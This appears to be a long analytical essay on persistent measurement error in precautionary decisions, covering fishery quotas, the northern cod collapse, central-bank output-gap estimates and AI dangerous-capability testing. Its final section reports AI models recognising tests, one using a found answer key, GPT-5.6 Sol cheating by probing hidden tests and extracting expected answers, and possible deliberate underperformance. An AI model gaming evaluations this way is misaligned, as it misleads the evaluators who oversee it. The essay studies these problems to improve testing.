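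The assumption that society gains nothing from nature until the policy starts has a larger effect. Garcia argues that it matters little when the deadline is short, and his numerical comparison supports this. Without a deadline, it matters a great deal. Suppose a forest provides benefits every year with or without protection, and x^α/α is the present value of those benefits if the forest is frozen at its current level. Protection then adds only the part of this value that would otherwise be lost, which is 46% at Q = 1, so the full-information threshold rises from 0.40 to 1.46.

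More volatility then lowers the full-information threshold, from 2.36 at Q = 0.5 to 1.17 at Q = 1.5. Freezing the stock also ends its fluctuations, which is worth more when the fluctuations are larger. Garcia's contrast between full and partial information therefore depends on treating unprotected nature as worthless, although the conversion factor e^(−αP/2) does not.

This result does depend on how the stock moves. The shocks in this model are permanent, whereas many natural stocks tend to recover after bad years. Ludkovski's *A Simulation Approach to Optimal Stopping Under Partial Information* (2009), one of the sources for Garcia's method, includes an example in which the hidden state keeps returning to a normal level. If the log stock did this at a rate of 0.5 a period, with Q and n both equal to 1, the variance rate of the estimate would settle at 0.38, compared with 1 for the stock.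 Noise would then make the estimate move less and weaken the reason to wait, which is closer to Garcia's claim.

The policy is also all or nothing. Garcia notes that governments can adjust most environmental measures after adopting them, and suggests studying the timing and strength of a policy together. A government that can tighten protection in steps risks less by starting early.

The model's most doubtful assumption for real environmental indicators is that all the error in the signal is random. Garcia motivates the model with the Living Planet Index, which also has persistent errors. *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024) found that the index's method overstates declines. For example, when a population's record contains a zero, the method adds 1% of that population's average to every count, so a disappearance looks like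 a hundredfold fall. Without the zeros, the global index falls to 51.9% of its 1970 level instead of 32.7%.

An early error in the index can also persist for decades, because each year's value is calculated from the previous year's. Four records of a single viper population, from 1974 to 1977, changed the final index for one large region from 1.72 to 0.83. Toszogyova and colleagues caution that even a corrected index could be too high or too low, because researchers did not choose the populations as a representative sample.

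In Garcia's model, an index that understates the stock delays protection. Suppose the signal understates the stock in the ratio 32.7 to 51.9, and the policymaker does not know this. Her filter eventually passes the whole offset into her estimate, but P does not change. At Q = n = 1, she still acts when her median estimate reaches 0.29, but a correct estimate would by then be 0.47. If the errors instead accumulated without fading, noise would lower the expected benefit she should require, as in the asset model of Childs and colleagues.

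## How measurement error misled fisheries managers and central banks

Every year, fisheries managers set a catch quota for a stock that nobody can count. If the quota is too high for too long, the stock collapses and may not recover. Here the stock is the hidden state, a survey is a reading, and the precaution is to cut the quota or close the fishery. Because the danger is that the stock will fall too low, managers act when the estimate is below a threshold.

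### Leaving a fixed stock in the sea

A small fish stock has few parents and a large one runs short of food, so growth is fastest in between. In a common model, a stock of x grows by r × x × (1 − x/K) a year, where K is the largest stock the environment can support. With r = 1 and K = 100, a stock of 50 adds 25 a year and a stock of 90 adds only 9.

Fisheries economists call the stock that remains after fishing the *escapement*. Clark showed in 1973 that a manager who knows the size of the stock should aim for the same escapement every year. She lets the fleet take everything above the target and closes the fishery when the stock is below it. Reed proved in 1979 that random shocks to growth usually leave this target unchanged.

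The reason is that the manager must weigh today's catch against next year's stock. Leaving one more ton in the sea reduces today's catch by a ton and adds an average of 1 + r(1 − 2x/K) tons to next year's stock. The amount added varies between good and bad years, but the average doesn't change. At a discount rate of 5%, the manager breaks even when that average is 1.05. With the numbers above, this gives a target of 47.5.

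Reed's proof requires the manager to know the stock when she sets the quota. In practice, she has only a survey.

### Why error seemed to justify larger catches

In *On uncertain renewable resource stocks* (1986), Clark and Kirkwood dropped Reed's assumption that the manager knows the current stock. To make the problem solvable, they still assumed that she learns the exact escapement, the stock left after harvest, at the end of each season. Their best policy was less cautious than Reed's at some stock levels, and in rare cases it led to the stock's extinction.

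*Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty* (Sethi, Costello and colleagues, 2004) models random errors in stock growth, surveys and how closely the fleet keeps to its quota. Each error was at most 10% in the "low" case and 50% in the "high" case. When only the survey error was high, the best policy was to close the fishery when the measured stock fell to about 30, instead of 47.5. A less accurate survey therefore seemed to justify fishing a stock that looked more depleted.

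Part of the drop in the closing point comes from how Sethi and colleagues define measurement error. Each reading is the true stock multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so a reading of 45 could come from a stock of 30 or one of 90. If all factors are equally likely, the average stock behind that reading is 49.4, which is higher than the reading itself. But this bias would lower the closing point only from 47.5 to about 43. Sethi and colleagues explain the rest with the intuition that a stock measured slightly below 47.5 may really be above it, in which case some fishing is worthwhile. They could not prove that this gain outweighs the harm when the stock is smaller than it looks.

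Their policy is more cautious when the survey gives a high figure. Above the closing point, it leaves 30 to 40% of each additional measured ton in the sea, whereas a constant-escapement rule lets the fleet take all of it. They compared the two policies over 50 simulated years, starting from a measured stock of 100:

| Size of the errors | Profit and extinction risk, best policy | Profit and extinction risk, best constant escapement |
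|---|---|---|
| None | 506, 0% | 506, 0% |
| All low | 502, 0% | 502, 0% |
| High for growth only | 502, 0% | 500, 0% |
| High for the fleet's catch only | 490, 0% | 490, 0% |
| High for surveys only | 439, 0% | 417, 2% |
| All high | 433, 0% | 306, 57% |

Under constant escapement, a survey that reads too high is dangerous because the quota rises ton for ton with the error. When all errors are high, the best constant target is 69. Suppose the true stock is 100, the survey reads 45% too high, and the fleet exceeds its quota by 40%. The manager sees 145 and subtracts the target of 69 to set a quota of 76. The fleet then tries to catch 106, which is more than the whole stock.

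A higher fixed target does not solve this problem. *Why fisheries collapse and what to do about it* (Roughgarden and Smith, 1996) compared managing for maximum economic return to balancing a marble on top of a dome. It recommended aiming for ecological stability instead, with a target of 75% of carrying capacity (K). In the simulations by Sethi and colleagues with all errors high, that target lowered the extinction risk from 57% to 43%, with a profit of 299.

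### Using the whole history

The manager in that model forms her belief from the latest survey alone. Sethi and colleagues made this assumption partly to allow comparison with earlier work and partly because the full problem was too hard to solve. They noted that a manager who also used past surveys could do better.

*Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (Memarzadeh and Boettiger, 2018) solves the full problem with an algorithm from robotics. It imagines a stock that five successive surveys put at 51, 54, 49, 51 and 75. If the target is 50, a manager who trusts each survey sets quotas of 1, 4, 0, 1 and 25. A manager who remembers the earlier surveys suspects that the last one is too high. For example, if her estimate before the last survey is 51 with an uncertainty of 5, and the survey's random error is 10, she gives the survey a weight of 0.2. Her new estimate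 is 55.8, so her quota would be about 6.

History also explains the disagreement about low readings. Suppose that three managers would all close the fishery below 50, and all receive a reading of 45 from this survey:

| Belief before the survey | Estimate after it | Chance that the stock is above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 31% |
| 40, with an uncertainty of 5 | 41 | 2% |
| 55, with an uncertainty of 5 | 53 | 75% |

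A manager with no earlier belief about the stock has some reason to allow fishing after a low survey, because the stock could easily be larger than measured. If earlier surveys were also low, that reason almost disappears. Only a manager with good evidence of a larger stock should discount the low reading and keep fishing. Memarzadeh and Boettiger's exact solution shows the same pattern. When a reading roughly matches earlier evidence, the best catch is about the same as it would be without survey error, or slightly smaller. It is larger only when earlier evidence points to a larger stock than the latest survey does.

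The two models disagree less about high readings. Sethi and colleagues' policy of leaving more fish after a high survey is a crude way to discount the survey, and a manager with a long record can judge more precisely how much to discount it.

Memarzadeh and Boettiger ran 100 simulations of each policy at survey errors from zero to 15%. They cite an average error of about 36% for real stock assessments, so this range is modest. Without survey error, constant escapement and the whole-history policy did almost equally well. As the error grew, many stocks under constant escapement went extinct and the policy's economic value fell sharply. The whole-history policy kept the stock and the economic value close to what a manager with perfect surveys could achieve.

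They also tested a common rule of thumb that sets the quota at 80% of the level meant to give the maximum sustainable yield. It coped with survey error better than constant escapement but was always less profitable than the whole-history policy. Survey error made stocks more likely to collapse under this rule too, but it barely reduced the rule's economic value, because the collapses came late and the calculation discounts future catches.

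Another test looked at managers who misjudged the size of the survey error. When surveys were perfect but the whole-history manager assumed they were poor, she did almost as well as a manager who knew the truth. Ignoring a real error did far more harm. Memarzadeh and Boettiger attribute this difference to extinction, because a run of overestimates can destroy a stock, while the effects of too little fishing can be reversed.

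The asymmetry is a good reason to err towards a larger s, but their simulations favour it by assuming that the manager knows exactly how the stock grows and that survey errors are independent from year to year. If a stock starts to decline for a reason outside the model, a manager who assumes too much random error will dismiss the first bad surveys and respond late. And if the errors persist from year to year, a long history of readings can make her confident in a wrong estimate.

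Records of real stocks provide a weaker test. When Argentine hake recovered slightly in 1995, the constant-escapement rule raised its recommended catch at once, while the whole-history policy raised it more cautiously. But actual catches of hake and of European plaice almost always exceeded what any of the policies recommended. *Four conservation challenges and a synthesis* attributes the hake collapse to managers' assumption that their surveys were perfect. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because even the rule that assumes perfect surveys would have allowed smaller catches than those taken.

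### Northern cod

The cod off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland illustrate the effects of persistent error. Fleets from more than a dozen countries caught about 800,000 tons in 1968, and the stock then declined. In 1977, Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 miles and restricted catches to let the stock rebuild.

In 1987, government scientists estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tons and calculated that Canada's reference fishing rate would allow a catch of about 290,000 tons the next year. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, reports that by 1990 the scientists believed the 1986 stock had been only about 60% of the size they had calculated in 1987. The assessments before 1987 had also been much too high.

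The scientists had two sources of data, the commercial fleet's catch rates and a research vessel's surveys. Catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet had become more efficient. The surveys always indicated a smaller stock than the catch rates did. The scientists usually chose an estimate midway between the two, although they had no good reason to weight them equally.

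The survey result jumped in 1986. The scientists found the jump easier to believe because they already suspected that unusually cold water had made the 1984 and 1985 results misleadingly low. According to Baird and colleagues, a later analysis supported the scientists' doubts about the low results but showed that the 1986 result was far too high. A single bad reading had a large influence because the survey series was short and the method left much to judgement.

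The fleet's growing efficiency caused a persistent error that increased with time, so each year's catch rate seemed to confirm the last. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) describe a worse case, in which catch rates rose as the cod declined, inflating estimates of the stock when it was small. The role of catch rates is still not settled. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, points out that not all the supposed lessons of the collapse have been checked against the data.

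A simple calculation shows why an offset of this size is so dangerous. Suppose that estimates are always two-thirds too high, and that a manager wants to leave 50 in the sea:

| True stock | Estimate | Quota | Stock left in the sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| 45 | 75 | 25 | 20 |
| 60 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 75 | 125 | 75 | 0 |

The fishery closes only when the true stock falls to 30. Above that level, the more fish there are before fishing, the fewer remain afterward. A constant overestimate never protects the stock, whereas random errors sometimes would.

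By early 1989, the scientists had corrected most of the error. Their new estimate implied a catch of 125,000 tons, but the government set the quota at 235,000, and boats caught about 250,000. *An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL* (Lilly, Shelton and colleagues, 1999) reports that managers had suspended the fixed fishing rate and chosen to reduce quotas gradually, to spare the industry hardship. As the stock shrank, boats caught a larger share of it each year. The paper cites simulations which suggest that reducing quotas gradually, instead of keeping the fixed rate, turned a severe decline into a collapse.

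Canada closed the northern cod fishery in July 1992. Oceans North's *Will Northern Cod's Past Also Be Its Future* (2019), an account by a former employee of the fishermen's union, says 20,000 people lost their jobs. The measurement error helps explain why the danger went unnoticed until 1988, but it doesn't explain why the 1989 quota was almost twice what the corrected estimate supported.

The revision also confused people about when the fish disappeared. Much of the steep fall in the estimates between 1987 and 1989 was the correction of an old error, but it led people to believe that the stock collapsed in the mid-to-late 1980s, which U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod* calls a mistake.

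Survey errors shared across age groups also made it harder to identify the cause of the collapse. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, note that biologists who blamed a rise in natural deaths had assumed that survey errors for fish of different ages were independent. If one survey overcounts every age group and the next does not, the difference looks like a sudden rise in deaths. Lilly and colleagues conclude that fishing was ultimately the main cause, and that the roles of cold water, scarce prey and seals need more study.

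Better methods have not made the uncertainty small. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) estimates the spawning stock at 2.0 times one of its reference levels, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.3.

### Output gaps

Central banks try to keep inflation stable by raising interest rates when the economy runs above its capacity and lowering them when it runs below. The *output gap* is the difference between actual output and this capacity, usually expressed as a percentage of capacity. It is a hidden state because nobody can observe how much an economy could produce without pushing up inflation.

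Economists usually estimate capacity from the trend in output, which is hardest to estimate for the most recent period. If growth slows, they cannot tell at first whether the economy has fallen below its trend or the trend has weakened. Suppose a central bank thinks capacity is growing by 4% a year when it has slowed to 3%. After five years, the bank overestimates capacity by almost 5%, so an economy at full capacity appears to have room to grow.

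Orphanides and van Norden measured such errors for the United States in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002). They applied several standard methods to the data available at each date and compared the results with estimates for the same dates that used decades of later data. The revisions were highly persistent and of the same order of magnitude as the gap itself. The real-time estimates were especially unreliable around the turning points of the business cycle, when policy mistakes do the most harm.

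To find the cause of the error, Orphanides and van Norden also ran the methods on the final, revised data, cutting off the series at each date. This separated the effect of revisions to the published statistics from the effect of not knowing what came next. Most of the error came from not knowing how the trend would continue, so better statistics would have helped only a little. Methods that also used inflation data were no more reliable.

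With errors this large, a central bank should respond much less to the measured gap. If the error has the same standard deviation as the gap and is independent of it, the best estimate from a single reading is half the reading. Waiting a few quarters to confirm the reading adds little, because the error persists.

### The inflation of the 1970s

Orphanides argued that such an error contributed to the high American inflation of the 1970s. In *The Quest for Prosperity without Inflation* (2003), he reconstructed the output gaps that policymakers saw at the time. Productivity growth had slowed, but official estimates of capacity took years to reflect this. The economy therefore seemed far below capacity when it was not, and interest rates that now look much too low seemed reasonable. He concluded that a policy rule economists later recommended would have produced similar inflation if the Federal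 Reserve, the American central bank, had applied it to those estimates.

The rule is a version of the one that John Taylor proposed in 1993:

interest rate = normal real rate + inflation + a × (inflation − target) + g × (estimated gap).

Suppose that the estimated gap equals the true gap plus a constant offset b. In the long run, the true gap is zero and the interest rate must equal the normal real rate plus inflation, so the last two terms must cancel. This gives

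inflation = target − (g/a) × b.

Taylor's rule for setting interest rates gives a weight of 0.5 both to inflation's deviation from its target and to the gap between output and the economy's capacity. If the central bank believes output is 4 percentage points further below capacity than it is, inflation settles 4 points above the target. No single decision looks reckless, because at each meeting the supposed slack offsets the excess inflation.

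Critics accept that the estimates were poor but doubt that they explain the whole episode. With a target of 2%, an offset of 4 points would lead to inflation of 6%, but American consumer price inflation exceeded 10% in several years. Oil prices account for part of the difference. Clarida, Galí and Gertler, in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability* (2000), also estimated that before 1979 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by less than expected inflation rose. That would have let inflation grow even with perfect estimates of the output gap. Orphanides replied that, with the data available at the time, the Fed's response to inflation looks strong enough, and that its mistake was to respond too strongly to the output gap.

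Taylor questioned whether policymakers believed the official estimates of the output gap, which he thought serious analysts had already discounted. Edward Nelson blamed policymakers' mistaken theory of inflation more than measurement error. In *The Great Inflation of the Seventies* (2005), he argued that officials attributed inflation to forces such as union wage demands and thought monetary policy could do little about it.

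These explanations can reinforce one another. In the formula, the effect of an offset depends on g/a, so the same error changes inflation more when a bank responds weakly to inflation. If a is 0.25 instead of 0.5, an offset of −4 raises inflation by 8 points instead of 4. The measurement explanation also has a weakness, because inflation that stays high for years despite supposedly ample spare capacity is evidence that the estimate of capacity is wrong. A bank that treated the offset as a second unknown could have learned about it from inflation, so a full account has to explain why officials were slow to do so.

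### Responding to changes

One remedy is for the central bank to respond less to the estimated output gap. Halving the response coefficient g halves the inflation caused by an offset in the estimate, but it also weakens the response to real recessions.

Orphanides and Williams proposed a different remedy in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (2002), which is to set the *change* in the interest rate instead of its level. In terms of the output gap, a rule of this kind is

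change in interest rate = a × (inflation − target) + g × (change in estimated gap).

A constant error affects this quarter's and last quarter's estimated gaps equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The calculation does not use the normal real interest rate, which is also hard to estimate. Interest rates can settle only when inflation is at its target, however wrong the estimate of capacity is.

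Looking at changes cancels the error exactly only if the error is constant. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 points and a quarterly autocorrelation of φ, its quarterly change has a standard deviation of 2 × √(2(1 − φ)). This is 0.4 points at φ = 0.98 and 0.9 points at φ = 0.9. For purely random error it is 2.8 points, more than the error in the level. The gap also changes less from quarter to quarter than it varies over a whole cycle, so changes give a clearer signal than levels only if the error is more persistent than the gap.

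Such a rule can also respond in the wrong direction after a deep recession. If the gap improves from −6 to −5 while inflation is on target, the rule raises interest rates even though the economy is still far below capacity.

The larger problem for a decision about precautions is that changes do not show whether the state has passed the critical level. The central bank can ignore the level of the gap because inflation eventually reveals the error, and the bank can usually repair the damage. Fishery managers may not discover their error until the stock has collapsed. A rule based on changes would not have solved the problem with cod catch rates either, because the error grew as the fleet became more efficient, and this looked like growth in the stock.

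### Measuring persistent error from past revisions

Fisheries scientists and economists both found these errors by comparing old estimates with later ones for the same date. Fisheries scientists call it a "retrospective" problem when new data repeatedly lower the estimates for past years. An organisation can measure its own persistent error the same way, provided it keeps the original version of every estimate it used to make decisions.

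Fisheries managers and central banks can measure their past errors by subtracting the later estimate for each date from the original one. The average of these differences estimates the constant part of the error, their standard deviation shows how much the error varies around that average, and their autocorrelation shows how slowly those variations fade. If the cod scientists had known in 1987 that their estimates were typically two-thirds too high, they could have reduced the calculated catch from 290,000 tons to about 174,000.

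A short record gives a less precise estimate of the offset than it seems to. Suppose that 20 quarterly estimates were too low by an average of 1.5 points, and that the errors had a standard deviation of 1.0 and an autocorrelation of 0.8. Because of the autocorrelation, the 20 quarters carry only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, so the standard error of the average is about 0.67, compared with 0.22 if the errors were independent. The analyst should add 1.5 points to her next estimate and use an s of √(1.0² + 0.67²), or 1.2. If her model had reported an s of 0.5, her safety margin for a 5% risk should rise from 0.8 to 2.0.

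The calculation has to exclude the most recent estimates, because there has not yet been enough later data to correct them. Including them makes the differences look too small. A change of method can also make an old record of errors a poor guide to new ones.

Later estimates also contain errors, and an error that affects both the original and the revised figure does not appear in the difference between them. Lilly and colleagues suspect, for instance, that misreported catches in the early 1990s are the main reason their model of the cod stock does not fit the data. Further surveys cannot recover the missing catch records. Past revisions therefore usually give a minimum for s, and the analyst has to add an allowance for errors that the revisions did not correct.

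## How estimates of dangerous AI capabilities go wrong

AI developers have a much shorter record of revised estimates than fisheries scientists or central banks, so they have learned about their errors mostly by examining their capability tests.

A dangerous-capability test gives a model tasks that resemble steps towards some harm and counts how many it completes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the hacking exercises used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. In each exercise, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI also has two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. For biology and chemistry, AISI compares models' answers with those of experts, who average 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions.

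Testers cannot directly observe how much a model would help someone do harm in the real world. A test score records what the model did in one set-up, and from this testers have to infer what it could do with better tools, and then what it could do against a real target.

A model's failure on a test can be as misleading as a success. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, when AISI first tested it. But the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the result was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. A later version of the same model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

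### Time horizons

Testers often summarise a model's results as a *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, where the length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists horizons for leading public models. METR, a non-profit research organisation, gives each model about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and fits a curve to the results. In a review of its own method in March, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

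p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. Anyone who sets a critical level in hours has to state which probability it refers to.

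A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people 12 hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours, a misreading that one of the measure's main creators corrects in a note for METR (2026).

Errors in horizon estimates are multiplicative, so it is convenient to count them in doublings. An estimate that is half the true horizon is off by one doubling, whether the true horizon is ten minutes or ten hours.

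### Errors by direction and persistence

Some error in these scores is random, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The larger errors persist:

| Source of error | Usual direction | Why it persists |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Low | Testers keep the same tools and limits for each model |
| Recognising the test | Unknown | Repeating a test does not make it resemble real use |
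| Broken tasks | Usually low | They stay in the suite until someone audits it |
| Leaked tasks | High | Later models can train on the same public solutions |
| Rewarded cheating | High | The same loophole is open to every later model |
| Tests that are too easy | Unclear | The suite has no harder tasks to separate strong models |

### Weak elicitation

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability. AISI lists techniques such as better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, and choosing the best of several answers. Testers can also embed the model in a *scaffold*, a program that guides it through a task. If they leave out something that would help, the score understates the model's ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about a test configuration if it doesn't state the elicitation used.

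Further training already had a large effect on early models. METR (2024) found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised its score on a set of agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as GPT-4 had gained over its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Among recent measurements, the largest gap comes from the computing budget. Testers usually cap the number of *tokens* (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that a model can use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% cyber horizon of the strongest models from about 2 hours to 14 hours, or 2.8 doublings. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's earlier description of the suite takes 12 hours, but the gap would still be large if that figure were somewhat too high.

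A cap on tokens can lower a strong model's measured time horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. According to AISI, a task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task needs millions. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which determine a strong model's horizon. One of AISI's cyber ranges, a simulated attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

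An attacker may not face the token limits used in testing. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular, an average AISI run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Testing is expensive because it takes many tasks and many repeats, but an attacker may need only one success. Buying more tokens takes no special skill. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% from raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau.

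More computing does not help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains were largest where a model could check its own work, for instance by running code. AISI and Irregular also note that, based on METR's results, the gains may not extend to all software tasks.

A model's measured capability also depends on the choice of scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on general office-style tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, compared with 6 points for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14. One scaffold also had different tools from the others. The results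 did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so a tester cannot correct for these gaps by measuring them once and adding the difference to every later score. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4 months at the smaller budget, they would double every 2.5 months at the larger one, and the underestimate would grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. A fixed token budget therefore makes AI capability appear to grow more slowly than it does, the reverse of the error in the northern cod estimates.

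Independent testers may have the most trouble with elicitation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like in 76% to 89% of cases, against 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. The study also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's verbal signs of test awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training.

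Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic used a method that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

These figures measure whether models recognise a test, not how that recognition affects their scores, which it could raise or lower. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was taking a particular web-research test, found the answer key and used it. This would make the model look better at research than it is. A model may also refuse a request or hold back, which would make a dangerous ability look weaker. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models interpret being tested in different ways, with different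 effects on behaviour, so the overall rate of awareness is not a reliable guide to those effects.

The main concern with tests of whether a model behaves safely is that it behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmark scores may then be too optimistic. Suppose, as in an example by Vishwarupe and colleagues, that a model deceives its users in 5% of test cases and that the acceptable rate is 10%. If the model's deception rate is 20 percentage points higher in ordinary use, the true rate is 25%, and the model fails a standard it appeared to meet. Running the test more times would not reveal this, because averaging does not remove a persistent error. Testers have to compare the model's behaviour in test-like and ordinary settings.

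A model deliberately underperforming would be the most worrying form of this error, because it could hide the ability a test is meant to measure. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 in internal use found no instances of deliberate underperformance. This is some evidence that obvious cases are rare, but weaker evidence about cases the monitoring could not detect.

### Broken and leaked tasks

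OpenAI has audited two coding tests that developers widely used to track progress. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of that test's 500 tasks, chosen because an OpenAI model often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws, such as requiring the solution to use a function name missing from the instructions.

In total, 82 tasks were broken, or about 16% of the test. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 84%. This ceiling may partly explain why the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

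The same test also erred in the other direction. Its tasks come from public software projects, so their solutions can end up in training data. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or details of the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth about 6 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's release notes. Leaks and broken tasks therefore partly offset each other, but nobody could have known by how much from the score alone.

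OpenAI then recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with human checks had found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and software engineers had put the figure at 34.1%; OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

If all of the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least a third of them. Some of these tasks have checks so incomplete that unfinished work passes. Models probably also passed some by copying solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models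 did this.

Broken tasks lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Suppose 30% of tasks are impossible. A model that can solve 20% of the rest scores 14%, which is 6 points too low, while one that can solve 90% of the rest scores 63%, which is 27 points too low. As with a fixed token budget, the error grows as models improve, so progress looks slower than it is.

SWE-bench measures general coding skill, which is not dangerous in itself, but OpenAI tracks such skills under its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. Tests that developers keep private should leak less, but fewer people can find broken tasks in them.

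### Rewarded cheating

In June, METR (2026) could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts:

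| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The standard method's interval excludes 71 hours because it reflects uncertainty about the tasks and attempts but not about how to treat cheating.

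METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. A fisheries manager with a long record discounts a surprising survey in a similar way. This approach is reasonable while the trend holds, but it would make METR slower to recognize a model that had really jumped ahead. For cyber risks, the cheating may itself be evidence of danger, since finding a loophole in a test takes some of the same skills as finding one in a computer system.

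### Tests that are too easy

When strong models solve nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer measure how much they differ. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking exercises on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without a cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models, even though it knows the cap makes them look weaker.

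METR has the same difficulty. In January, it expanded its suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). By February, it described even the larger suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026).

Near the top of a task suite, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the curve that the analyst fits. In an example from METR's March review, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the fitted curve slope more gently, and because the suite had few long tasks to constrain the curve, the gentler slope produced a longer horizon. A mistake in METR's fitting method also inflated horizons, and correcting it lowered those of recent models by up to 20%.

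The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR likely overestimated the length of many of the tasks with the longest estimates, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. It roughly calculated that correcting for this would lower those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

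### Why successive models share an error

Testers use the same test suite on successive models, so the suite's offset, b, affects every model's score. For example, if the suite's long tasks are shorter than METR thinks, every model that solves them gets too much credit. Each model's score also has an error specific to that model, e.

If b has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings and e has a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in any single horizon has a standard deviation of 0.58 doublings, and the errors for two models tested on the same suite have a correlation of 0.74. So if the suite underestimated the last model's horizon, it will probably underestimate the next one's too. A developer who has tested ten models on one suite has ten readings that all share the same value of b.

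The shared error b cancels when two models are compared, so the estimated difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.42 doublings. A suite can therefore rank models fairly well and still be a poor guide to whether any of them has passed the critical level.

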